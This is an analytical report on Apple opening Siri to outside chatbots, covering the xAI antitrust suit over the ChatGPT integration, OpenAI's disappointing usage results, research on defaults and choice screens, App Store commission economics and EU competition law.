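This theory can't explain how OpenAI gained its lead, though Siri might have helped OpenAI keep it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, two years before Siri could use it, and JURIST notes that ChatGPT quickly gained a large share of the market.

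The smartphone theory was harder to follow. The complaint said Apple had been "blindsided by major innovations in AI" and had turned to OpenAI to protect its smartphone monopoly, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration*. A good chatbot in Siri could make the iPhone more attractive, but people who come to depend on ChatGPT can switch to Android and keep using it.

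xAI also said that it had asked Apple for a place in Apple Intelligence and that Apple had refused. This is more specific than the rest of the complaint, and it suggests that Grok's absence from Siri was Apple's decision. It doesn't show that OpenAI had any say in that decision, which matters because the alleged wrong was an agreement between the two companies.

The plaintiffs' remaining complaints were about the App Store. They accused Apple of pushing Grok down the rankings, taking too long to approve its updates and leaving it off the "Must Have" list, where ChatGPT often appeared. Musk had said that no competitor of OpenAI could reach the top of the download chart. X users replied that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had done so earlier that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices* (2025). ChatGPT was already in Siri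 when DeepSeek reached the top. This disproves Musk's general claim, though Apple could still have treated Grok unfairly.

### How Apple and OpenAI replied

On September 30, 2025, both companies asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the deal wasn't exclusive, didn't shut competitors out of the market and hadn't harmed X Corp. or xAI, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants Jurisdiction Briefing In Apple-ChatGPT Integration Antitrust Suit* (2025).

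Apple added that antitrust law didn't require it to work with every chatbot company at once, regardless of quality, safety or commercial terms. It later wrote that the plaintiffs had found "no court that has ever accepted this theory of exclusive dealing". By Apple's account, they argued that the deal must be exclusive because Siri had no other chatbot and Apple had turned several away.

MacRumors reports that in January 2026 Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from the App Store unless xAI stopped it from making nude and sexualized deepfakes. This came too late to explain why Apple turned xAI down before August 2025, but it shows why Apple might want to choose which chatbots answer inside Siri for safety reasons.

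MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that Musk's companies wanted "to give their business grievance a legal patina". Musk helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, so he had a motive for suing, but his companies' claims could still be valid.

The argument about harm was more substantial. As JURIST explains, xAI would have to show that it lost money because the alleged conspiracy reduced competition. Losing users to a more popular chatbot wouldn't be enough.

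### Does the 55% figure hold up?

The plaintiffs claimed that the deal affected up to 55% of potential chatbot prompts. According to Belanger, the figure comes from dividing 1.5 billion daily Siri requests by 2.7 billion daily chatbot prompts, which gives about 55.6%.

This calculation would be wrong even if every Siri request were a potential chatbot prompt. People already send the 2.7 billion prompts to chatbots, so the Siri requests should be added to the total. The share would then be 1.5 billion out of 4.2 billion, or about 36%.

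The real share must be far lower, because most Siri requests could not reach ChatGPT. According to Belanger, the defendants pointed out that the link was optional and worked only on newer iPhones. Siri also handled many requests itself.

Suppose 40% of Siri requests came from supported devices, a quarter of those came from people who had turned ChatGPT on, and Siri sent one in ten of the remaining requests to ChatGPT. ChatGPT would then get 15 million requests a day, or about 0.6% of 2.7 billion. These percentages are invented to show how quickly the number shrinks.

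The number relevant to the data theory is even smaller, because OpenAI could train only on requests from people who had linked a ChatGPT account and left training enabled.

xAI had to write its complaint without usage data, which Apple and OpenAI held. Its "up to 55%" figure was a maximum, and Siri's use of ChatGPT could have grown. But the figure counts every Siri request, so it is almost no help in estimating how much business Grok lost. OpenAI later complained to the court about the link's poor results, AppleInsider reported. That complaint fits the limits described above better than the 55% figure does, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it.

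### Reaching iPhone users without Siri

iPhone owners could install Grok, Claude or Gemini from the App Store, so xAI was plainly wrong about the iPhone as a whole when it claimed in the complaint that owners who wanted a chatbot had "no choice but to use ChatGPT". xAI's better argument was that these apps lacked the "functionality, usability, and integration" that ChatGPT had through Siri.

Newer iPhones have an Action button on the side that the owner can set to open an app or run a shortcut. Every iPhone that supported the ChatGPT link when xAI sued had this button, so someone who preferred Grok could open it with one press. They could also tell Siri to open it.

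| Route to iPhone users | Open to Grok in August 2025? | How it compares with ChatGPT's link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An app from the App Store | Yes | The user has to install and open the app |
| The Action button | Yes | The user has to set up the button first |
| Asking Siri to open the app | Yes | Siri opens the app but doesn't pass on the question |
| CarPlay | No, Apple opened it to chatbots in March 2026 | It works only in the car, and the developer has to update the app |
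| Siri passing on a question and showing the answer | No | Only ChatGPT could do this |

Someone reading a rental contract on their phone might want a clause explained. To use Grok, they would open the app, add the contract or a screenshot, and type the question. With ChatGPT turned on, they could ask Siri, agree to send the contract, and read the answer without leaving the page. This saves perhaps half a minute, which is useful but unlikely to sway someone who already prefers Grok.

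ChatGPT's bigger advantage was that Siri could suggest it. Someone who had turned on the extension but hadn't thought to ask a chatbot about the contract might accept the offer, and no button or app could make Siri suggest Grok in the same way. Siri AI no longer makes such offers, so ChatGPT's remaining advantage there is mostly convenience.

CarPlay is limited evidence for Apple because Apple opened it to other chatbots seven months after the suit began. The change shows that Apple was later willing to give competitors more access, but it doesn't show that they had enough in 2025.

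### From the refusal to dismiss to the settlement

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on November 13, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that he gave no reasons and told both sides to file more arguments. He also suggested that resolving the case without a jury might be better, according to *Apple, OpenAI Can't Yet Nix XAI Antitrust Suit, Judge Says* (Varona, 2025). His order contained no finding that the deal was exclusive.

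In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused the plaintiffs of destroying evidence and asked Pittman to order them to stop. In July, Apple sued OpenAI in a separate case. *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Apple suspected OpenAI of using stolen information to speed up its hardware work. By that summer, the two companies no longer looked like allies protecting each other's markets, though they could have conspired in 2024 and fallen out later.

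On September 14, the day Apple released iOS 27, Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple. xAI had become part of Musk's SpaceX by then and appeared in the case as SpaceXAI. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that Pittman dismissed the claims "with prejudice", which means the companies can't bring them again. The filing's only explanation was that the two sides had resolved the claims.

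The settlement doesn't show who was right, because a voluntary dismissal is not a finding, as Constantin (2026) points out in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. Apple might have paid Musk's companies, promised Grok a place in Siri or given them nothing.

OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms of SpaceXAI's deal with Apple, arguing that they might undermine the claims OpenAI still faced, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. For example, if Apple had agreed to let Grok into Siri, OpenAI could have told the court that its own contract with Apple evidently didn't prevent this.

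Pittman ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of the settlement for private review, Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports. By September 18 he had denied OpenAI's request to see it, finding that it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. This may be a slight hint that the settlement doesn't promise Grok a place in Siri. But Pittman could also have thought that access granted in 2026 didn't affect whether the 2024 deal was legal.

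That is the latest known ruling in the case. In October 2025, Pittman scheduled the trial for a four-week period beginning October 19, 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). It isn't clear whether the trial went ahead then. The settlement left the claims against OpenAI in place, and Musk's companies still have to show how OpenAI's agreement with Apple affected competition, even though Apple is no longer a defendant.

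### How the plan to open Siri affects the case

Extensions would help OpenAI on the question of exclusivity. If Apple could build a menu for Claude and Gemini, test it for months and discuss it with their makers, OpenAI's contract probably didn't forbid other chatbots. The plan is also evidence against the idea that Apple was trying to protect OpenAI's lead.

The plan is less helpful on the question of harm. Opening Siri in 2027, for example, wouldn't make up for any users Grok lost in 2025. Musk's companies could also argue that Apple's work on Extensions shows it was technically possible to include other chatbots, and that Apple waited too long. But a delay by Apple is not evidence of a promise to OpenAI, and after the settlement Musk's companies can no longer sue Apple over the delay.

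Extensions also might not give xAI what it asked for. If Apple admitted Claude and Gemini but refused Grok the reported entitlement, xAI would have the same complaint about access that it had in 2025.

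## Would a place inside Siri win a chatbot many users?

Only OpenAI has tried this, and it says ChatGPT's place in Siri brought far fewer users than it had hoped. The same may not be true for Claude or Gemini, because some of the possible reasons for the poor result might not apply to Extensions.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI thought the link could bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report of May 14, 2026. In the 2024 talks, Apple compared the opportunity to its deal with Google over search in Safari, the iPhone's browser. An OpenAI executive told Bloomberg that Apple wouldn't say exactly what the product would be and asked OpenAI to "take a leap of faith", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Reports that OpenAI Is Unhappy With Apple Deal* (2026).

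This was ambitious, because making $2 billion a year from $20 monthly subscriptions would take about 8.3 million subscribers, and more after Apple's cut. If one in twenty regular users of the link upgraded (an invented rate, and probably a generous one), ChatGPT would need about 167 million regular users in Siri. The new subscribers would also have to be people who wouldn't have subscribed anyway.

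OpenAI mostly blamed Apple. Its executives complained about the small windows and the need to say "ChatGPT". They also thought the integration had hurt ChatGPT's reputation, The Next Web reports, because the short answers made it look less capable than it was. The anonymous executive said that Apple hadn't "made an honest effort".

OpenAI's user studies found that Apple's customers overwhelmingly preferred the ChatGPT app to the built-in version. This is plausible, since the app had features the built-in version lacked, including a lasting memory, a wider choice of models and more advanced voice features, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI considering suing Apple because ChatGPT integrations weren't a money fountain*. But the finding weakens OpenAI's complaint. If people prefer the app and can install it for free, a more prominent place in Siri might not have changed their habits much.

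By May, OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside firm on their options. Bloomberg reported that these included sending Apple a notice alleging breach of contract, without necessarily suing. An OpenAI employee also told The Information that the company was considering legal action (Tilley, *OpenAI's Apple Partnership Sours*).

Daring Fireball objected that the Bloomberg report didn't name any contract term that Apple had broken. Expecting a deeper integration doesn't create a contractual right to one. AppleInsider added that agreements with large platforms often leave design and placement to the platform's owner. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't judge how strong OpenAI's claim would have been, but the public complaints seem to be more about a bad deal than a breach of contract.

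### What OpenAI told the court

In filings that came out on September 23, 2026, in the Texas lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's companies, OpenAI wrote that it had hoped for a "halo effect" from Apple's promotion and brand, as well as more subscriptions. 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' coverage, calls this OpenAI's first public comment on how the partnership had gone.

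In January 2025, about a month after ChatGPT launched in Siri, OpenAI judged that the integration was off to a slow start and lowered its forecast of how many extra weekly users it would bring, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026). OpenAI wrote that by the time xAI sued that August, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming".

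The public can't tell from the filing how many people used ChatGPT through Siri, because the key figures are blacked out (Homola 2026, *Propadák jako alibi?*). "Dramatically underperforming" is also relative to a forecast that outsiders can't see. If OpenAI had expected 100 million extra weekly users and got 20 million, it could fairly call that a dramatic shortfall, but most chatbot companies would still be delighted to gain 20 million.

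OpenAI had a strong interest in a low usage figure because Musk's companies were still suing it, and the less people used the ChatGPT integration, the weaker the companies' claim that it shut out competitors. *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favor before trial. The people who complained in May also had a motive, since OpenAI was then preparing a possible claim against Apple.

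The lowered forecast of January 2025 is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI made it seven months before xAI sued, when it had no obvious reason to understate the link's success. Its opponents could also have demanded the underlying documents. So the link very probably disappointed OpenAI, though it's impossible to say by how much.

OpenAI asked to be the only outside chatbot in Siri for two years, but Apple refused, according to InternetUA's report on the same filing. The contract let Apple add similar products. OpenAI's executives also worried that Apple would quickly find another AI partner and OpenAI would lose its head start, according to 凤凰网. So OpenAI thought at the time that being the only outside chatbot in Siri was valuable. It was the only one for almost two years anyway, but it didn't get the users it wanted.

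### Why did so few people use it?

OpenAI has offered more than one explanation, and they point to different futures for Extensions.

One explanation is friction. InternetUA reports that OpenAI saw the multi-step setup as an extra obstacle. If this was the main problem, Extensions as Gurman described it would keep most of that friction and add another step, because users would first have to install the provider's app. But friction can't be the whole explanation, because tens of millions of people will go to some trouble for a product they want, and Daring Fireball points out that ChatGPT was the top app in the App Store for most of those two years.

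Another explanation is that the audience was small. TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’* reports that OpenAI told the court hardly anyone was using Apple Intelligence. In December 2024 the features worked only on recent devices, and people had little reason to ask the old Siri difficult questions. This explanation is the most hopeful one for Claude and Gemini, because more people own supported devices now. If Siri AI gets them into the habit of asking harder questions, an outside chatbot in the same menu could benefit.

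The third possibility is that people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. Those with the app gained only a small convenience from the Siri link, and those who had never wanted a chatbot were unlikely to look for one in Siri's settings. OpenAI's user studies fit this explanation best. It would apply even more strongly to Extensions, because everyone who used Claude through Siri would already have the Claude app.

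OpenAI also told the court that its market share was generally falling while ChatGPT was in Siri, as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok won users. None of those rivals had a chatbot in Siri, so chatbots could grow without a place there. The fall in OpenAI's share is weaker evidence that the place was worthless, because the share might have fallen further without it.

### From partners to opponents

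On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in a California federal court over an unrelated matter, alleging a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level" to steal trade secrets for OpenAI's planned hardware, according to ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple also named two of its former employees: Tang Tan, who helped design the iPhone and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI earlier that year.

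Apple claimed that a former employee had exploited a security bug and that OpenAI encouraged job candidates to bring Apple hardware to interviews. OpenAI responded in early August with a blog post and a set of private messages. According to OpenAI, some of the messages showed Apple staff asking Liu for help finding files after he had left (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple, publishing private emails to counter trade-secret claims*). OpenAI also wrote that Apple's outside lawyers had mixed up two surnames and emailed the wrong person.

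Apple asked the judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from using the alleged secrets while the case continued. OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it did "not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". On August 6 it asked the court to dismiss the case, and on August 31 it filed its formal response to the injunction request, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). OpenAI has since told the court that a former employee took confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and has asked for time to consider counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

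Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thought the case could become very big but had a weakness. California law allows employees to leave for a competitor, so he saw nothing illegal in OpenAI hiring hundreds of people from Apple. But if they took documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI", he told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026).

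The lawsuit doesn't directly threaten ChatGPT's place in Siri. Apple says the integration agreement is separate and that it isn't challenging that agreement, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). But the falling-out is a warning to other providers, because Apple decides how visible a chatbot is inside Siri, and a provider that starts competing with Apple elsewhere can do little to get better treatment.

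### What experiments on defaults found

OpenAI's experience is a single case, and the numbers are missing. Economists have better data on the similar question of how much it matters that a device comes with a default search engine or browser.

The most useful study is *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025) by Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues. They recruited a representative sample of people who used the web on desktop computers, and randomly changed how Google's users came to choose between Google and Microsoft's Bing. The results differed a great deal with the method:

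- **Asking people to choose:** when Google users had to pick a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points.
- **Paying people to try Bing:** among those who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep using it afterward. They had also come to think better of its quality.
- **Changing the default:** when the researchers switched the default from Google to Bing, many people never switched back. The authors put this down to inattention.

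From these results, the paper estimates that Bing would gain about 15 percentage points if people judged its quality accurately and faced no obstacles to choosing it.

Extensions looks most like the first of these but is weaker, because the researchers made everyone choose, whereas Apple reportedly planned a list in Settings that most iPhone owners might never open. The result on defaults also counts against outside chatbots, since Siri AI is the default and people who don't think about the choice will go on using it.

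The experiment that paid people to use Bing is the best evidence that a place in Siri could win a chatbot many users. People who had avoided Bing changed their minds once they used it, and many iPhone owners have presumably never tried Claude. If a place in Siri got them to try it, a fair number might stay. But the participants used Bing for two weeks because they were paid to. Apple has no plan to pay people to try Claude, and a single answer in a small window is a much poorer trial than two weeks of ordinary use.

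Choice screens, which ask people to pick a product from a list, have had mixed results. Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo studied them for search engines on Android phones in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*. Google lost less than one percentage point of market share in Europe but more than ten in Russia. Russia had Yandex, a local search engine that many people already knew and liked. Europe had no equivalent, and its screen appeared only on new or reset phones.

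Smaller browsers gained iPhone users in the European Union after March 2024, when Apple had to start showing people there a screen for choosing a default browser. Brave reported that its daily installations on iPhones in the EU rose from about 7,500 to 11,000. Mozilla reported that the number of daily Firefox users on iPhones roughly doubled, rising 99% in Germany and 111% in France. Both companies were campaigning for stronger choice screens and had reason to publicize good numbers. Both browsers also started from a very small share, so even if all their new users came from Safari, Safari's share would have barely changed.

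People only have to choose a default search engine or browser once, which gives it a big advantage over a chatbot in Siri. After someone makes Firefox their default browser, every link they tap opens in it. Someone who turns on Claude in Siri would still have to ask for it by name or select it each time, at least under the plan Gurman described in March. Turning on Claude would therefore affect usage less than changing a default browser does, because people could forget about Claude each time they ask a question.

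On the other hand, people find it easy to use several chatbots, while few use several search engines. Claude could gain from Extensions without replacing Siri AI or ChatGPT if people used it for one kind of task, such as help with a long document. The differences between chatbots may also be easier to notice than those between two pages of search results, so a good first answer could do more to win users.

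The Russian result suggests that the gains would go mainly to chatbots people already want. Gemini and Claude are well known, which helps them, but it's also why many of their likely users already have the apps.

### The two forecasts

The reported App Store section is the part of the plan most likely to bring a chatbot provider new users, because it is the only part that could reach people who don't have the chatbot's app. Most of the rest would make the app more convenient for people who already have it, although the optimistic forecast is that a menu in Siri would put Claude and Gemini in front of hundreds of millions of people.

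The pessimistic forecast for rival chatbots is that users will find Siri AI good enough without them. Siri AI no longer suggests ChatGPT, and its access to personal data gives it an advantage over outside chatbots.

Reviewers' experience so far doesn't fully support either forecast. Gurman and Viticci both found Siri AI too weak for demanding work, so people who use chatbots for that work still have a reason to want another one. It's less obvious why they would want it inside Siri. Research and programming involve long answers, files and a lot of back-and-forth, which are easier to handle in a full app than in a panel over other apps.

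That leaves a fairly narrow range of questions for which a chatbot in Siri is the best choice. They have to be too hard for Siri AI but have answers short enough to read in a small window, and it helps if they concern something already on the screen, such as a clause in a rental contract. People probably don't have such questions often enough to subscribe to a chatbot they weren't already using. Apple can narrow the range further each time it improves its models.

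On this evidence, Extensions in the form Gurman described would probably lead existing users of Claude and Gemini to ask them a few more questions, but bring in few new users. If Apple instead showed every iPhone owner a list of chatbots when they first set up Siri, the European browser results suggest that a smaller company such as Anthropic might see a large percentage increase in users from a modest base. A real default would do much more. If the settings Gurman described in May would let Claude handle every Writing Tools request without the user naming it, people who gave the choice no further thought would keep using Claude. The same would be true of Inference Providing, if Apple ever offered it to the public.

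## What would Apple earn from opening Siri?

Apple would earn a commission when people subscribe to a chatbot through the App Store. Gurman mentioned this income in March, and Thurrott thought it explained the plan, since Apple could charge chatbot makers "garbage fees" on subscriptions that people start on its devices.

But Apple already collects this commission, whether or not a chatbot works in Siri. If someone installs the Claude app today and subscribes inside it, Apple handles the payment and keeps a share. The Extensions feature would add to Apple's income only if it led more people to subscribe this way.

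In the US, Apple takes 30% of a subscription during the subscriber's first year and 15% after that. Rates can vary by country (iClarified, *Apple Set to Top $1 Billion From AI Apps*, 2026). In the European Union, the rates since October 1 have been 26% in the subscriber's first year and 15% afterward (Apple, 2026).

Suppose a menu in Siri leads someone to install the Claude app and subscribe for $20 a month, or $240 a year. Apple gets $72 in the first year and $36 in the second. If the same person subscribes on Anthropic's website, Apple gets nothing, even if they use Claude through Siri every day.

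| How the person pays | Apple's rate | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the app, US | 30%, then 15% | $72 | $36 |
| In the app, EU (same price, ignoring tax) | 26%, then 15% | $62.40 | $36 |
| Through a link in the app, US, at present | None | $0 | $0 |
| Through a link in the app, US, if a court accepts Apple's proposal | 15%, then 10% | $36 | $24 |
| On the provider's website, without using the app | None | $0 | $0 |

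### What US courts let Apple charge

The rate for links in US apps is at the center of a long lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let apps link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links from January 2024, but took 27% of what people spent within seven days of tapping one, or 12% for subscriptions in their second year. In April 2025, the judge held Apple in contempt of court and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases.

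An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. It ruled that Apple could recover costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling the links. The law firm Perkins Coie reads the ruling as ending the large profits Apple had made on such purchases. Apple can't charge anything until Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate.

On August 13, 2026, Apple proposed rates of 15% for standard apps and 10% for subscription renewals, with lower rates for small developers. The table assumes that "renewals" means payments after the first year. If the term covers every monthly payment after the first, Apple would get only $25 in the first year. *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) quotes MacRumors as reporting that a fee limited to the direct cost of the links would be zero, but that Apple argues zero wouldn't reflect the value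 it provides to developers.

Apple has appealed the contempt finding to the Supreme Court, which will hear arguments on January 11, 2027. A ruling should come by the middle of that year, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). If Apple wins, it might return to something like its old rates, which would bring in $64.80 in the first year of the $20 monthly subscription and $28.80 a year after that. If it loses, the judge will probably set a rate between zero and Apple's proposal.

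Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Microsoft makes Copilot, which Gurman listed as a candidate for Siri, so at least one possible provider is already opposing the commission in court.

If Apple launched Extensions in early 2027, it would not know what it could earn from US users who pay through links.

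### How many subscribers would cover Google's fee?

Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for the technology behind Siri AI. To earn that much in commission, Apple would need about 13.9 million extra subscribers in their first year, when each brings in $72. It would need about 27.8 million if all of them were past their first year, or about 18.5 million with an even mix of new and older subscribers.

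These figures assume that everyone pays $20 a month, stays for the full year and uses Apple's billing. If half of the new subscribers paid on the web, Apple would need twice as many. It would need fewer if some chose expensive plans, since one person on a $200 monthly plan earns Apple as much as ten on the $20 plan.

The subscriptions also have to be additional. Someone who drops ChatGPT for Claude doesn't add one, although Apple can still gain from the switch. If the person had paid for ChatGPT through Apple for more than a year, Apple was getting 15%. The new Claude subscription would start again at 30%, so Apple's income from that person would double for a year.

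The original Siri link brought OpenAI less than it had hoped. If the link had brought in $2 billion a year in subscriptions, Apple's 30% share would have been $600 million.

### What AI apps already bring in

The best public estimate, from the app analytics firm AppMagic, is that Apple collected nearly $900 million in fees from generative AI apps in 2025. Mendes cites the figures, which the Wall Street Journal reported, in *Apple made roughly $900M from generative AI apps in 2025*. The monthly total rose from about $35 million in January to $101 million in August, then fell as fewer people downloaded ChatGPT. ChatGPT accounted for about three-quarters of the fees, or roughly $675 million, and Grok for 5%.

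AppMagic (2026) explains that it estimates revenue from apps' positions in the top free and top grossing charts across all countries, not from Apple's accounts. The ranks are public, but AppMagic has to estimate how much money each one represents. To calculate Apple's fees, it presumably also has to estimate how many subscribers are past their first year. The $900 million figure could therefore be off by a fair amount.

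AppMagic expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. *Apple to soon earn a billion US dollars thanks to AI*, from heise online, reports that AppMagic didn't expect the lower rate for older subscriptions to reduce Apple's income, and points to rising prices and growing demand for AI apps.

That forecast now looks low. Spending on generative AI apps was 108% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from Sensor Tower, another research firm, in 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2*. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports that spending was up 103% in the third quarter, when ChatGPT became the world's top-grossing app for the first time. If Apple's fees also doubled, they would reach about $1.8 billion for the year. The true figure is probably lower, because Sensor Tower also counts Android spending and Apple now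 takes its lower 15% rate on more subscriptions.

Sensor Tower also expected AI apps to take in more than $4 billion through in-app purchases in the first half of 2026. If half of that came from Apple's devices and Apple kept an average of 25% (both guesses), it would have earned about $500 million in six months. So $1 billion to $1.8 billion is a reasonable range for all of 2026.

Apple earned commission as Claude grew, without letting it into Siri, which makes it harder to argue that Apple needs Extensions to profit from chatbots. Sensor Tower ranked Claude seventh among generative AI apps by revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and second a year later. By the third quarter of 2026 it was eighth among all apps.

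If Extensions raised the 2025 total by a tenth, Apple would gain about $90 million a year, equal to the commission on 1.25 million new $20-a-month subscriptions. The one-tenth increase is hypothetical, but it seems generous if Extensions mostly serves people who already have the apps.

Even an extra $1 billion a year would add less than 1% to the revenue of Apple's services business, which includes the App Store and took in $30.7 billion in the June quarter of 2026 alone. But that quarter's revenue was below analysts' expectations, and Apple partly blamed changes to the App Store, according to TechSpot's *Apple's services business is finally feeling the pain of losing control* (2026). Sensor Tower found that US App Store spending fell 6% in the second quarter, and Appfigures estimated that Apple's US commission revenue was down 18% for the year.

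Mobile game revenue is also falling, and AI subscriptions are one of the few large sources of App Store income that are growing quickly. Apple may be looking harder for such income. In September, AppleInsider's *Trying to squeeze more profit out of the App Store* (2026) relayed a report that Phil Schiller had left his App Store role because Apple wanted to make more money from the store.

### Can providers avoid the commission?

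In the US, a provider can link from its app to its website and pay Apple nothing on purchases made there, though it must still offer the same subscription through Apple. On a $20 subscription, the provider keeps $14 in the first year if the user pays through Apple, and nearly all of it if the user pays on the web. Anthropic could charge $17 on its website and still earn more from each new subscriber than it does through the App Store.

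ChatGPT cost no less on the web than in the app when The Decoder's *The biggest moat in AI* looked at the fees. OpenAI may have decided that easier sign-ups were worth the commission. People are more likely to finish a purchase when they can confirm it on the phone without typing in a card number, and OpenAI still keeps 70% of the subscription price. But if the courts keep the fee for links at or near zero, providers will have a strong reason to start offering discounts on the web.

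A more basic problem for Apple is that many people who turn on Claude in Siri will already pay Anthropic directly or have an account through work. If Extensions lets them sign in to those accounts, as the ChatGPT link does, they'll get their paid features inside Siri and Apple will get no commission.

Apple could try to charge for the connection itself. The Information reported before WWDC that some Chinese developers were reluctant to connect their apps to the new Siri because they feared fees. Apple had told some of them that it wouldn't charge a commission at first but hadn't ruled out doing so later, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple wants apps to integrate with Siri in iOS 27*. Apple was courting companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

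Those talks were apparently about letting Siri carry out actions inside apps, so we can't infer from them what Apple would charge a chatbot provider. But they show that even the possibility of a fee can put companies off. Providers already pay to answer each question, and a fee for every request from Siri would make free users even more expensive to serve.

### Apple's other motives

Charles Rinehart, the investment chief at Johnson Asset Management, told the Wall Street Journal that Apple could act as a "toll road" for AI companies. These companies spend heavily on chips and data centers, while Apple spends a fraction as much and collects a fee from whichever chatbot people choose. Rinehart's firm owns Apple shares, so he has a financial interest in the idea, but the commission figures support it.

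Apple can already collect a commission on AI subscriptions sold through the App Store. Extensions would strengthen its position by making Siri another place where AI companies compete for users, on terms Apple sets. But people can avoid the commission by subscribing on a laptop, and OpenAI is developing hardware that could also let it bypass Apple.

Apple could earn much more by selling a default position, as it does to Google for search. A list of chatbots that users have to turn on and call by name has no such position. Apple could sell one if a setting sent all of a user's harder questions to one provider, but there is no report that it plans to charge for such a setting.

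Keeping iPhone owners is probably worth more to Apple than the commission. If someone switches to Android, Apple loses the sale of their next phone as well as the commission on their apps. The sale of an $800 phone equals about eleven years of commission at $72 a year, although the commission, unlike the phone's price, is nearly all profit. But probably few people would switch because Claude doesn't work in Siri, since they can install the Claude app on their iPhone.

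Extensions might also help Apple bargain with the companies that supply its models. In 2025, Anthropic's reported price was about $500 million a year higher than Google's. Apple would need about 6.9 million subscriptions to earn that much in first-year commission. A better deal on the models behind Siri AI could easily be worth more than the extra commission from Extensions.

But offering Claude as a chatbot wouldn't make Anthropic a ready replacement for Google, because Apple would still have to adapt Anthropic's models to Siri and agree on a price. Extensions would give customers a fallback during a dispute with Google and show Apple which chatbots customers like.

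### What Apple could lose

If users sent questions to Claude instead of Siri AI, Apple wouldn't lose any direct income, because Siri AI is free, and it would save the cost of answering them. But it would lose some of the recordings and text that users agree to share for training, and it would have fewer chances to learn where its assistant fails.

The larger risk is to customer loyalty. Siri AI works only on Apple's devices, so people who rely on it have a reason to buy another iPhone. Extensions could make the iPhone more attractive now but also easier to leave later, because people who rely on Claude can take their subscription and past conversations to an Android phone.

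Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how good Siri AI is. As long as it can't handle demanding work, people who need that work done will use another chatbot anyway, so Apple loses little by putting that chatbot in Siri. If Siri AI catches up, the same menu could lead people to switch from an assistant they would otherwise have been happy with, and an extra $90 million a year in commission would do little to make up for losing them.

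## How do competition rules affect who can plug into Siri?

Competition rules have had the most effect in the European Union, where the law gives rival assistants a claim to many of the iPhone features that Siri uses. Apple has responded by keeping Siri AI off iPhones there. Japan has a similar law, but it has had little effect on assistants so far. No US rule requires Apple to open Siri to chatbots, and in mainland China the government decides which AI models Apple may use.

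### Access by permission and access by law

If Anthropic wanted Claude to work with Siri through the reported Extensions system, Apple would decide whether to grant the entitlement and could change its terms later.

If a law compels access, Anthropic can request a feature on the grounds that Apple's own assistant has it. Apple can still set conditions, but it has to justify them, and a regulator can fine it for refusing access.

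Competition rules can also require Apple to give rivals much broader access than the hand-offs planned for Extensions. European law bases the access rivals can request on what Siri itself can do, so Anthropic could ask for Claude to start by voice command, see what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. Claude would then be a replacement for Siri AI and wouldn't need to work through it.

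### What EU law requires of iOS

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "gatekeepers", and only to the services the Commission has named. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's named services as iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and Safari.

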